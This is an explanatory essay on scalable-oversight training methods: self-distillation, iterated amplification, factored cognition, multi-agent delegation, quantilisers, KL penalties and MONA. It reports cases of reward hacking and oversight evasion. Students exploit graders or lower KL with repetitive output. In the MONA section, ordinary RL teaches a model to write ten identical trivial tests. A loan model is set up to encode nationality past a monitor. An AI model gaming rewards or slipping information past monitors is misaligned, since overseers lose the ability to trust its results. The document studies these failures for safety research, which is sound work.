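Agrawal and colleagues therefore return to DAgger. Their method, DistIL, uses the ordinary imitation loss at the points the student reaches. It also keeps the part of the update that the usual shortcut drops, so the update for a token also reflects problems that the token causes later. They assume that the feedback makes the teacher at least as good as the student on average, by some standard that doesn't have to be specified.

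They tested DistIL against GRPO, SDPO and other methods. After five hours of training on science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 71.1% with the better version of GRPO, 73.0% with SDPO and 76.1% with DistIL. The three methods ranked in the same order on Olmo3-7B, at 62.7%, 68.8% and 71.9%. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, DistIL narrowly beat SDPO, 48.2% to 46.7%, and GRPO scored 40.5%.

The gains on single subjects are less reliable than these averages. In physics, DistIL beat the next-best method by more than eight points with each model. But when Agrawal and colleagues reran SDPO with Qwen3-8B, it scored 63.6% on biology, compared with 56.8% in the original paper, a difference of about seven points that is nearly as large as the best gain.

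The hard maths problems are more relevant to amplification. Agrawal and colleagues collected 738 problems that the models never solved in their own attempts. GRPO learned nothing from them, because every attempt earned the same reward of zero. The other methods could use worked solutions. Training Qwen3-4B to copy these solutions lowered its score on a separate competition, AIME 2025, from 50.3% to 43.1%, whereas DistIL, which showed the same solutions only to the teacher, raised it to 55.3%.

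Researchers still disagree about whether to count later disagreements with the teacher when correcting each of the student's choices. DistIL did worse and became less stable when Agrawal and colleagues left them out, while Fu and colleagues recommend leaving them out to reduce noise. Song and Zheng report that in another study, counting later disagreements but giving them less weight worked better than counting them in full.

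### Feedback as a specification

SDPO has no reward model, but somebody still decides what goes into the feedback. Programming tests specify what a program should do, and they can have gaps. When an attempt passes, Hübotter and colleagues show it to the teacher under the heading "Correct solution". If a program passed the tests by exploiting a loophole, the teacher would see it under the same heading.

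A judge's written comments are less exact than tests, but training doesn't directly push the student to earn praise. A comment affects the student only by changing the teacher's probabilities. This may help, because a capable teacher could ignore a comment that makes no sense. But if a judge wrongly praises a bad answer, the teacher may well become more likely to write that answer, and the student will learn to do the same.

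How far such an error can spread depends on whether the teacher changes. Suppose the student at first writes some bad answer one time in a million, and mistaken praise makes the teacher twice as likely as the student to write it. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, the student's rate can rise to two in a million. If the teacher is updated to the student's new weights after every round, and the praise has the same effect each time, the rate after ten rounds is about one in a thousand. This result is close to that of the earlier case in which a team picked the better-looking of two answers, and the rate grows for the same reason.

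Freezing the teacher may lower accuracy only slightly. In the programming experiment, the best accuracy was 48.8% with a frozen teacher, 49.3% with a slowly changing average of past students as the teacher, and 50.6% with a teacher that changed but stayed tied to the original. Letting the teacher change completely along with the student gave only 36.1%, and training eventually became unstable.

It is also somewhat unclear how much the content of feedback matters. Song and Zheng describe a method that gives the teacher a marking guide for each question. The student still improved on its starting point when the guides came from the wrong questions, so some of the benefit must come from something other than the specific criteria. In another study they discuss, feedback from a tutor weak in a subject was more likely to turn a correct first attempt into a wrong one.

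So feedback makes training depend partly on the specification again. The dependence is weaker than in reward training because the student learns from a model's interpretation of the feedback, not from a score it can directly increase. But the results above come from domains with tests or known answers, and an overseer that can't recognise a bad transit plan can't write useful comments on it.

### When the teacher goes along with the mistake

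In DAgger, a person tells the driver what it ought to do next. A language model acting as teacher instead predicts how the text is likely to continue, and once a text has gone wrong, the likely continuation may be wrong too.

When Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on maths, the teacher failed, in DAgger's terms, to recover from the student's mistake. The student had started repeating itself. After several repetitions the next one is easy to predict, so the teacher gave the repeated words high probability, and training hardly penalised the repetition.

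They identified two further problems in the common version of the method, which compares the models only on the token that the student wrote. First, most of those tokens got a negative reward, so training depended heavily on the few with a positive one, which could be filler words. Second, two models may split the same text into different tokens, and the teacher then gives a low probability to a token that it would have split differently, even though the text is identical.

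The student improved more when it was compared with the teacher on a whole set of tokens that the teacher considers likely. The student initially averaged 28.2% on five maths benchmarks. The common version raised this to 36.4%, ignoring the awkwardly cut tokens gave 40.7%, and comparing the wider set of tokens gave 41.7%. The teacher scored 56.0%, so more than half of the original gap remained.

Song and Zheng's survey contains other evidence for the same conclusion. In mathematical reasoning, the longer the student's unfinished text was, the less accurately a teacher continued it. When that text contained mistaken steps, a teacher could switch from preferring the right answer to preferring the student's wrong one. In one version of self-distillation, the average per-token difference between student and teacher could be low even though the answers were wrong. Some students also reduced KL(student,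 teacher) by learning to write very short, repetitive or meaningless responses, which is much like reward hacking, with the distance from the teacher as the exploited score. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) also traces a failure to supervision on the tokens that the student sampled, and leaves open whether training on final outcomes has a similar problem.

Tools make this worse, because one bad search or calculation puts false information into everything that follows. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement between student and teacher rose sharply after a tool error, and that the teacher's own predictions became less certain. It therefore gives the teacher's corrections less weight where disagreement is high. If disagreement at some step is four times as high as at the first step, the corrections there count a quarter as much.

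In tests, a student with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 24.2% on maths, science and programming with the new weights, compared with 20.0% with ordinary on-policy distillation. The new method also included a reward for the final result, but a reward alone gave only 11.3%, slightly less than the untrained student. This is an odd sort of correction, though, because the student gets the least help where it has strayed furthest, which is where DAgger was originally meant to help.

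Song and Zheng also describe attempts to fix the teacher. Some researchers train it on the student's unfinished texts, either once at the start or repeatedly as the student changes, so that it learns to recover from them. Others first check whether the teacher can solve a problem and use a reward if it can't.

### Correction together with reward

Many developers combine the teacher's corrections with reward training. A teacher can favour a token in an answer that turns out to be wrong, and a check of the final result can catch this. Song and Zheng report that on a set of logic tasks, correction followed by reward training worked better than doing both at once. The difference was smaller or absent in maths.

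Copying played a much smaller role in training GLM-4.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to its technical report, the developers trained a model with rewards on tasks such as web search and programming until progress slowed. They then used that model's answers as examples for a round of ordinary imitation, and resumed reward training from the improved starting point with harder tasks. They call the copying step self-distillation, but the new ability comes from the reward. If the first model had learned to exploit a flaw in the reward, the next model would have learned to do the same by copying its answers, unless somebody had filtered those answers out.

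Reward can also influence the student through its teacher, even when the student's own training uses none. For instance, Zhong and colleagues' teacher had been trained with GRPO. The student copies whatever such a teacher learned from its reward, and may also pick up other traits.

### The distance from amplification

SDPO and DistIL share the basic pattern of iterated amplification. A model does better with extra help, and a faster version learns to do without it. If the teacher is updated, the improved version then helps to produce the next target. The extra help is usually information, such as an error message or a worked solution, but it can also be computation. Song and Zheng mention teachers that run more internal processing steps than the student will have, and a method in which several models debate before they guide the student.

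SDPO lacks the person who breaks the problem down and whose judgements the student is supposed to learn. The test-writer's standards and the model's existing habits take the place of those judgements. This is enough for competition programming, but it gives no reason to expect a person's values would survive many rounds.

Agrawal and colleagues point out that their loss needs only samples of what the teacher would do next, not its probabilities, so a person could be the teacher. This would be slow, because the person would have to read the student's drafts and continue them from many different points. The student might also learn less from each example, since a person can offer only one continuation at a time. In one test by Agrawal and colleagues, a student that learned only from the teacher's most likely token did worse than one that learned from the top hundred.

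The design that Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018 suggests a less demanding arrangement. It already included a model, H′, that imitated the person's part. After H′ has asked its subquestions and received the answers, it has extra information in its context, like the teacher in SDPO. It could then give a probability for each token in the student's own draft, while people continued to teach H′ how to break questions down. No published experiment seems to have tried this, and it would still depend on H′ to detect when a draft has gone wrong instead of continuing it.

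## Can the system work without training a student at all?

The methods described so far all end by training a student, but a system can also use amplification without distillation. A pretrained model answers the subquestions, a person or a written program combines the answers, and the model's weights stay fixed. Since no student trains on the overseer's score, nobody has to get that score right in advance. However, the system has to repeat this slow process for every new question.

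### Factored cognition

Ought's early "factored cognition" experiments worked this way, with people in place of the models. In Ought's (2018) design, every question gets a workspace where one person can write notes, reply or ask subquestions. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for somebody else, who sees only what the question includes. The person asking divides a budget among the subquestions, which limits the size of the tree of questions. Nobody spends more than about 15 minutes in a workspace, so nobody can build up an understanding that isn't written down.

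A system without a trained student can, in principle, run any computer algorithm. If it fails at a problem, that is probably because people with 15 minutes each couldn't work out which steps to take. Ought expected trouble with exercises from the middle of a maths textbook, because readers normally build up the necessary concepts over many earlier exercises.

Ought did not plan to run the largest trees. Some of its example breakdowns take exponentially many steps, such as working out what a sentence means from all the possible pairs of phrases in it. Ought accepted this because it expected a trained model to eventually replace whole branches. Leaving out distillation removes the step that was meant to make the plan practical.

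### Supervising the process

Ought spent 2019 on splitting up the judging of answers. When language models later became good enough to answer many subquestions, it went back to splitting up the work itself. Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun explained why in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022).

An outcome-based system learns whatever makes its final results score well. In a process-based system, people choose each step because they have reasons to expect it to work. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched earlier copies unfold. The same approach could help with a transit plan, where people can check the steps now but won't have evidence about the outcome for a decade.

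Ought also argued that not optimising the whole system for a final score makes it safer, because nothing then pushes it towards gaming that score. But Ought conceded that neural networks are always partly outcome-based, because training sets every layer to whatever makes the whole network perform well. People can therefore supervise the steps between model calls, but not what happens within a call. Ought hoped that small calls would leave less room for hidden reasoning.

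### Reading clinical trials step by step

Ought tested the idea in Elicit, its research assistant. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer starts with a simple breakdown of a task, runs it on papers with known answers, finds the step that failed, improves it and repeats. A program called ICE shows the input and output of every model call.

One task was to find out which placebo a clinical trial had used. The simple version picked the most relevant-looking paragraph and had the model answer from that alone. When it failed, it had usually picked the wrong paragraph. The improved version checked every paragraph for evidence of a placebo, ranked the paragraphs, and described the placebo from the highest-ranked ones.

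| Task | Test items | Simple version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The gains are large, but some samples are small and the models are very old. The first task was also easier than it looks, because a search for a few keywords scored 94% on it. Keyword search scored only 10% on describing the placebo.

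Even this system depended on outcomes. The developers always had the correct answers and kept the changes that raised the scores, so they did by hand some of what training does automatically. They made few changes, understood the reason for each, and tested the results on papers they had set aside. But nobody has the correct answers to the questions amplification is meant for.

A good set of subquestions isn't enough either, because combining the answers is a separate skill. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that language models got about 40% of questions wrong even when they had answered all the subquestions correctly.

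### Models that delegate to other models

In more recent systems, the model itself decides how to split the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the user's text in a programming environment instead of giving it to the model directly. The main model receives little more than the text's length and a short sample. It writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends the pieces to helper models and collects their replies. At depth 1, the helpers only answer, but at greater depths they can cut up their own pieces and call further helpers.

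One test had 20 questions that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text of about 32,000 tokens. Scores are out of 100, and costs are averages per question.

| Set-up | GPT-5 | Cost | Qwen3-Coder | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | $0.16 | 0.1 | $0.05 |
| Code but no helpers | 43.9 | $0.69 | 17.3 | $1.77 |
| Helpers, depth 1 | 58.0 | $0.33 | 23.1 | $1.02 |
| Helpers, depth 2 | 65.5 | $0.33 | 19.0 | $1.61 |
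| Helpers, depth 3 | 76.0 | $0.39 | 21.1 | $1.67 |

GPT-5's helpers were the smaller GPT-5-mini, so they weren't exact copies. The extra depth added very little to GPT-5's running costs here because the model chooses how many calls to make and doesn't have to use the whole tree. Qwen3-Coder gained nothing beyond depth 1. It often made errors in its code, and at greater depths its helpers wrote faulty code too.

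On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with helpers, and 65.6% with helpers and hints about how to break the problems down. On the maths problems, using helpers without hints lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, but adding the hints raised it to 32.0%. Hints like these are roughly what the human contributes in Christiano's scheme, so this is some evidence that the human's part matters.

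The AI company Anthropic uses a similar design for web research. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead model with several helpers outperformed a single model by 90.2% on an internal test. The multi-agent system succeeded, for example, at listing the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a task that divides easily into separate searches. But a system with helpers typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with four times for a single agent. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance.

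Delegation may therefore help mainly because it uses more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and teams the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. The single model matched or beat the best team at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, for example, a DeepSeek model answered 38.3% of four-step questions alone and 33.2% when a planner divided the steps among workers.

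Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason. A helper's message is computed from the original text, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the full text does. But this reasoning applies to a model that makes perfect use of everything it reads. A real model may overlook details in a long text, so splitting the text can help, which probably explains much of what Zhang and colleagues found.

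*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found that teams of models scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models that could sample several answers or had a matched budget. In one of those studies, a single attempt averaged 67.0%, a debate between five models 71.5%, and a vote among five separate attempts 74.7%. Many of the audited systems were debates in which every model saw the same question, so the average is weaker evidence about splitting up a task too big for one model.

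### The cost of a full tree

If every question leads to b subquestions and there are d levels below the original question, the bottom level needs bᵈ calls. With ten subquestions per question, three levels need 1,000 calls at the bottom and 1,111 in the whole tree, while six levels need 1,000,000 at the bottom and 1,111,111 in the whole tree. At one cent per call, each answer costs about $11 with three levels and about $11,111 with six, even if the calls run in parallel to save time.

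The permutation task shows the same growth with b = 2. To find the 63rd power, the program halves the power five times. This takes 2⁵ = 32 look-ups at the bottom and one for each of the 31 questions above them, which gives the 63 look-ups mentioned earlier. Following the shuffle one round at a time takes the same number, so splitting the problem up saves no look-ups by itself, whereas a trained student answers in one pass.

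*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) claims that any problem a computer can solve can be split recursively, with an exponential reduction in the text that the model has to hold at once. This saves memory, but the number of calls can still be enormous.

Distillation, if it works, does the heavy computation in advance. Suppose each of six rounds trains a student on ten million answers, and each answer takes 11 calls, ten to helpers and one to combine their replies. That makes 660 million calls, as many as about 600 answers from the full six-level tree. After roughly 600 questions, training takes less compute than running the tree, ignoring the compute for the training updates. For a handful of very important questions, running the tree might still make sense.

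Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* distinguishes "training competitiveness", whether developers can afford to build a system, from "performance competitiveness", whether the finished system can do the jobs people want done. Leaving out distillation makes training competitiveness easy to achieve but performance competitiveness hard.

Replacing most of the people with models doesn't solve the problem either. If models handled 90% of the six-level tree, people would still have to handle 111,111 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, that is about 14 working years for one answer.

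Ought suggested storing answers and reusing them when a question repeats. This works very well for the permutation, since a cycle of five numbers needs at most five different look-ups. Questions about transit plans are much less likely to repeat exactly.

### Worked examples and notes

A trained student stores what it learned in its weights, and writing those lessons into the prompt can partly replace this. In Ought's tests, adding examples of experts' answers raised accuracy from 61% to 70% on how well participants kept to their treatment, and from 55% to 69% on language-processing papers. For one trial, the model's original answer included only that compliance was good, but with examples it also included the average daily intake of the supplement. The model imitates the experts without any training by continuing the pattern in its prompt.

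Notes can also carry lessons from one run to the next. Anthropic had a model try a faulty software tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description to prevent the mistakes the model had made. Agents that later read the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. So a system can improve without changing its weights, and people can read what it has learned.

But the model has to read the notes again on every call. If it read 10,000 tokens of notes on each call in the six-level tree, one answer would require reading over 11 billion tokens of notes. A prompt also can't hold everything that a student could learn from millions of examples.

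### Predicting what a team would have written

A pretrained language model predicts how a document is likely to continue. If the prompt looks like the opening of a report by a large team of careful transit experts, a good enough predictor should write something like the rest of that report. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines the general approach of choosing a prompt so that the likely continuation is useful. This approach aims at the same output as imitation-based distillation, but nobody has to assemble the team or train a student on its answers.

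Reppert and colleagues presented tasks as extracts from a nonexistent textbook or as posts on a statistics forum, and found that this worked better than plain instructions on some subtasks. They didn't test this systematically, because they expected later models to need such prompts less.

The predictor still has to do the computation needed to produce the report. If a prompt describes experts who have calculated the 63rd power of a shuffle, the model still has to calculate it, and may give a wrong answer in the experts' confident tone. Hubinger and colleagues were more worried that a predictor might treat an unusually good report as the likely work of another AI system, possibly a malicious one, and write what that system would write. The prompt would have to make human authors the more likely explanation, which gets harder as AI systems write more of the world's text.

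### Rewards in the underlying model

These systems don't train a student, but they still use a trained model to answer the subquestions, and developers today usually train such models partly with rewards. A model that has learned to write answers that impress judges may also write answers that impress the person who combines them. Leaving out distillation removes the amplified overseer's reward but doesn't undo any damage from earlier rewards. A developer could use a model trained only to predict text, but it would probably be considerably less capable.

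Without a training run, however, a student can't gradually drift towards a flaw, which was the process that worried Wei Dai. The team can still select flawed answers. A tree with 20 levels of choices between two answers spreads a rare flaw as far as the 20 rounds in the earlier example did, because it in effect picks the best-looking of about a million answers. But the tree has to generate all million answers for each question, and the flaw is back at its original rate for the next one. With distillation, each round trains the selection into the student, and the next round starts from that student. The computation needed to run a tree therefore also limits how hard it can search.

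### The record of steps

The main argument for running the full tree, despite the extra computation, is that its steps can be inspected, whereas a distilled student reproduces the tree's answers without the reasoning behind them. In the placebo task, the record showed that almost all the improvement came from checking each paragraph, and that an elaborate analysis of the trial's treatment groups contributed almost nothing. Anthropic's engineers used similar records to learn why agents were missing obvious information.

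A single model's written reasoning also leaves a record, but the model might have reached its answer another way. With separate calls, a developer can control what information each one receives. If the final call receives only the helpers' replies and can't solve the problem without them, those replies must have contributed to the answer.

A record of a million calls is too long for anyone to read, so people would need other models to search it. As models improve, developers have less reason to split tasks finely, so more of the reasoning happens inside single calls, where the record doesn't show it.

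Researchers also have a constant incentive to start training again. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 recordings of a larger model using helpers. The small model's scores with helpers rose by a median of 28.3%, and it ran more than three times as fast. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also studies recursive calling as a skill for models to learn. Reppert and colleagues listed distillation among the ways to make their method affordable.

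Ought had expected pressure to train all the parts together on a final score. Such training nearly always improves the score, but it also changes the parts until nobody can understand them separately. Ought imagined a component that would review proposed changes and reject any that would make another component's role less clear. It admitted that the pressure to train on outcomes was probably stronger.

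A compromise is to train a separate network for each step and keep the structure that connects them. In Ought's example of a search engine, one small network might learn to judge whether an author is an expert in the field, and another component would combine that judgement with others. This saves much of the computation and keeps a record of the main steps. Designers must again choose between imitation and reward for each network, but each network answers a question that a person may be able to check.

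## Can a flawed reward be made safe by optimising it less?

Designers who choose a reward don't have to maximise it. They can keep the student close to ordinary behaviour, which limits how much a flaw in the score can change what the student does. They can also reward each step separately, so that training never builds up a long plan for reaching a high score. Both methods still need a score, but it no longer has to be right about every rare or strange answer. A score that usually ranks bad answers above good ones will still do harm.

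### Quantilisers

In a paper for a 2016 conference, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described a way to limit optimisation. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, her "quantiliser" starts from a base distribution, which gives every possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It then ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction.

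Suppose the base distribution covers the transit plans an experienced planner might write. A maximiser would search all possible plans for the highest score. A quantiliser would pick at random from the best-scoring 1% of the plans the planner might write, which is roughly like having the planner write 100 plans and submitting the best.

Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a, and let q be the size of the slice, so q = 0.01 for the top 1%. The quantiliser takes each action in the slice with probability

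Q(a) = D(a)/q

and never takes the others. Several actions may tie at the edge of the slice. The definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) then divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities, so Q(a) still never exceeds D(a)/q.

That limit is enough to prove Taylor's main result. Suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), which the score leaves out and which is never below zero. Then

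Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantiliser's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of acting from the base distribution. So even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times.

No other method with the same guarantee can score higher on average than the quantiliser. The hidden cost might fall entirely on one unknown action, so any such method has to keep every action's probability at or below D(a)/q. The quantiliser achieves the highest average score within that limit by giving each action the most probability allowed, starting with the highest-scoring, until the total reaches 1.

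In the earlier calculation, maximising the score made a one-in-a-million bad answer almost certain, because it scored 0.1 more than the good ones. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 still includes the bad answer in its top 1%, but picks it with a probability of only 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. The size of the scoring error makes no difference, because the quantiliser uses only the ranking.

Making the flaw rarer also helps much more than it did under maximisation, where it only delayed the takeover. If the bad answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, the quantiliser gives it at most one time in ten million.

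The quantiliser limits good answers in the same way. If the base distribution contains a brilliant plan one time in a million, the quantiliser will propose it at most one time in 10,000. A smaller q gives better average scores, but the gains shrink while the limit on hidden cost keeps growing. If the base's scores follow a bell curve, the trade-off looks like this:

| q | Limit on expected hidden cost, compared with the base | Average score, in standard deviations above the base's average |
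|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 3.37 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | 3.96 |

Quantilisers also avoid a problem with "satisficers", agents that only try to reach a good enough score. A satisficer might build a maximiser to do the job, since a maximiser would certainly reach the target. If people almost never delegate their work to a maximiser, a quantiliser based on their behaviour will rarely do so either.

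### What the base distribution must be like

The guarantee compares the quantiliser with its base, so the guarantee is only as good as the base. If 1% of a planner's reports flatter the mayor, and flattering reports score highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will flatter the mayor every time. This stays within the guarantee, because 100 times the base rate of 1% is 100%. Quantilising protects against flaws that the base rarely exploits, but many known flaws in reward models involve ordinary behaviour, such as agreeing with the user.

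Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives a reason to hope that the base causes little harm that the reward fails to count. People who write a reward may forget some ways to fail, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. This seems reasonable for stacking blocks but less convincing for transit planning, where a common mistake can take a decade to show up.

The guarantee also assumes that costs are never negative, which rules out hidden benefits. Suppose half of a planner's ideas do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good. The planner's average hidden cost is zero, so the guarantee would limit the quantiliser's expected cost to 1/q times zero, or zero. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 does 100 units of harm every time. The guarantee fails because the quantiliser never picks the good ideas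 that offset the harm in the planner's average. A transit plan could easily have large side effects of both sorts, so designers should apply the guarantee to the average harm alone and ignore the benefits.

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games. The guarantee can weaken when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose a harmful plan takes six unusual steps, and a person would take each one 10% of the time, completing the plan one time in a million. If the agent quantilises each step separately with q = 0.1, and the unusual action scores highest each time, it completes the plan every time. Quantilising whole plans with the same q would limit this to at most one time in 100,000, but an agent that has to respond to events can't always choose a whole plan at the start.

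Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied a version for agents that learn from experience in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In the simplest case, the agent wanders until it has visited every state, and can then stay in any of them. Some states are corrupt, meaning the agent sees the wrong reward there. The agent picks at random among all the states with an observed reward of at least δ, instead of settling in the one with the highest observed reward.

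The best δ depends on f, the fraction of states that are corrupt. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have an observed reward of δ or more, as they would if rewards were spread evenly. At most f/(1 − δ) of those states are corrupt, and the others really are worth at least δ. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

This bound is highest when δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 1% of states are corrupt, the agent should choose among states with an observed reward of at least 0.9, and can expect a true reward of at least 0.81. A maximiser might settle in a corrupt state with a true reward of 0.

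Quantilisation suits a small set of states much better than written answers. Most possible strings of text are gibberish, so an agent can't treat them all as equally likely and has to start from something like human writing. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

### KL limits

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation in a different way. They subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the student moves away from the model it started as. Let b(y) be the starting model's probability for an answer y, p(y) the student's probability, and s(y) the score. Training then tries to maximise

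Σ p(y) s(y) − β KL(p, b)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best p has a simple form:

p\*(y) = b(y) exp(s(y)/β)/Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that this is the optimum, take logarithms and rearrange to get s(y) = β ln(p\*(y)/b(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the quantity above turns it into

β ln Z − β KL(p, p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the student. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p and p\* are the same, so the student does best by matching p\*.

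The penalty therefore multiplies the odds of the bad answer against the good ones by exp(0.1/β), because the bad answer scores 0.1 more. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | The bad answer's odds grow by a factor of | How often the student gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 7 times in a million |
| 0.02 | 148 | 1.5 times in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.0075 | 617,000 | 38% |
| 0.005 | 485 million | 99.8% |

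A student that always gives the bad answer is only ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, away from the starting model. With β = 0.05, the penalty for that distance is 0.69, far more than the 0.1 the student gains in score. With β = 0.005, the penalty is 0.069, which is less than the gain, so the student gets a higher net reward by giving the bad answer.

The formula matches the one for training without a penalty, with 1/β in place of the training time t. In this idealised model, a KL penalty therefore has the same effect as stopping training early, and β = 0.05 is equivalent to stopping at t = 20.

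A safe β also depends on the size of the scoring error, which nobody knows in advance. On a hard question, the good answers might score only 0.5. The bad answer would then be 0.5 ahead, and the student would give it about 2% of the time even at β = 0.05. A quantiliser would still give it only about once in 10,000 answers.

The two methods differ because the KL divergence is an average over answers, whereas a quantiliser limits how much the probability of each answer can rise. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6, from its base. A student that maximises its score within the same limit can give the bad answer about 38% of the time, because that one answer can account for nearly all of the permitted divergence.

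Designers can tune β by watching for signs of exploitation, as long as they can recognise them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, doubt that this will keep working. They point out that distance from the starting model isn't directly related to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is, and that the right β is difficult to judge if the overseer can't see the exploits. They object to quantilisers for a similar reason, since somebody has to choose q and the base distribution. Liu and colleagues' experiment supports their doubts about KL limits, because a penalty for drifting did not stop the students from learning to exploit the judges.

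### Limits in the distillation step

Wei Dai suggested quantilising during distillation. William_S had also written that designers might want to limit how far a reward-trained student can move from the original human demonstrations.

Quantilised distillation could be quite simple. The team answers each question many times and scores the answers, and the student learns by ordinary imitation from the top 1%. The base distribution is the team's own answers, so the student never trains on a strange answer that the team wouldn't write, even if the team would have scored it highly.

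This could also help a student that can't copy its teacher well. Suppose the block-stacking robot has learned to knock the pile over 98% of the time and to stack slowly the other 2%. The base here is the robot's own behaviour, and a score that ranks finished stacks above failures would put all the slow stacks in the top 2%. A robot trained on that top 2% would always build the stack. This wouldn't help a robot that never stacks slowly, because its top 2% would contain only failures.

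Over many rounds, though, this limit can stop keeping bad answers rare. Suppose the team in each round repeats the previous student's flaws at the same rate, and the designers quantilise with q = 0.01 each time. The bad answer can go from one in a million answers to one in 10,000 after the first round, one in 100 after the second, and every answer after the third. Using the original human answers as the base in every round would prevent this. But the final student then could not regularly give answers that people without helpers would almost never write, and amplification is meant to produce such answers.

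Christiano discussed such limits with Dai. He suggested a KL limit that keeps the student near an attempted imitation of the team, or something like his game in which the human and the AI system meet halfway. He thought these ideas were "tricky but maybe helpful". His larger concern was that people need to fix the overseer's flaws anyway, partly because amplification increases whatever optimisation the people on the team are already doing, so a flaw can spread even if the distillation step optimises only weakly. He hoped to fix the flaws mostly through "security amplification", which would make the overseer harder to exploit with each round.

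He seems right that a limit can't replace better oversight, but the two work well together. With a quantiliser's limit, the designers only have to make flaws rare compared with q, and they can measure their progress by testing how often the team produces known kinds of bad answer.

### Approval for each step

A student that acts over many steps can exploit a reward in ways that no single answer can. It might take one action that weakens a check and a second that benefits from this, while each action looks harmless to an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it gives the first action credit for the reward that follows the second.

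Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents" avoids that kind of credit. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly, instead of the action most likely to lead to a high reward later. The overseer considers the later consequences. The team's forecasts in reward-based distillation are based on the same idea.

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned this into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". (The senior author is Rohin Shah, who had questioned William_S about one-step rewards in 2019.) Ordinary training looks for actions that maximise

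the reward now + the expected sum of later rewards

MONA instead maximises

the reward now + the overseer's approval

where the approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action led to. The student can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

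MONA can produce a student better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer scores each action by forecasting the reward an expert would collect by finishing the task from that point. At every step, the student can copy the expert, and training moves it to another action only if the forecast for that action is higher. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the student then earns at least as much reward as the expert. This partly answers Dai's question about what rewards add to copying, though the proof assumes accurate forecasts and counts only the measured reward.

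### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. Gemini could therefore get more reward by writing correct but useless tests.

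Ordinary training taught it to do this. After about 500 training steps, given the task of sorting a list of numbers, the student wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program simply returned the list unchanged. The MONA student wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached a higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on a separate set of good tests. (The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, which they think affected its learning in subtle ways.)

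The second environment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone, earning 1 for matching the recorded decision and −1 otherwise. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the recorded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

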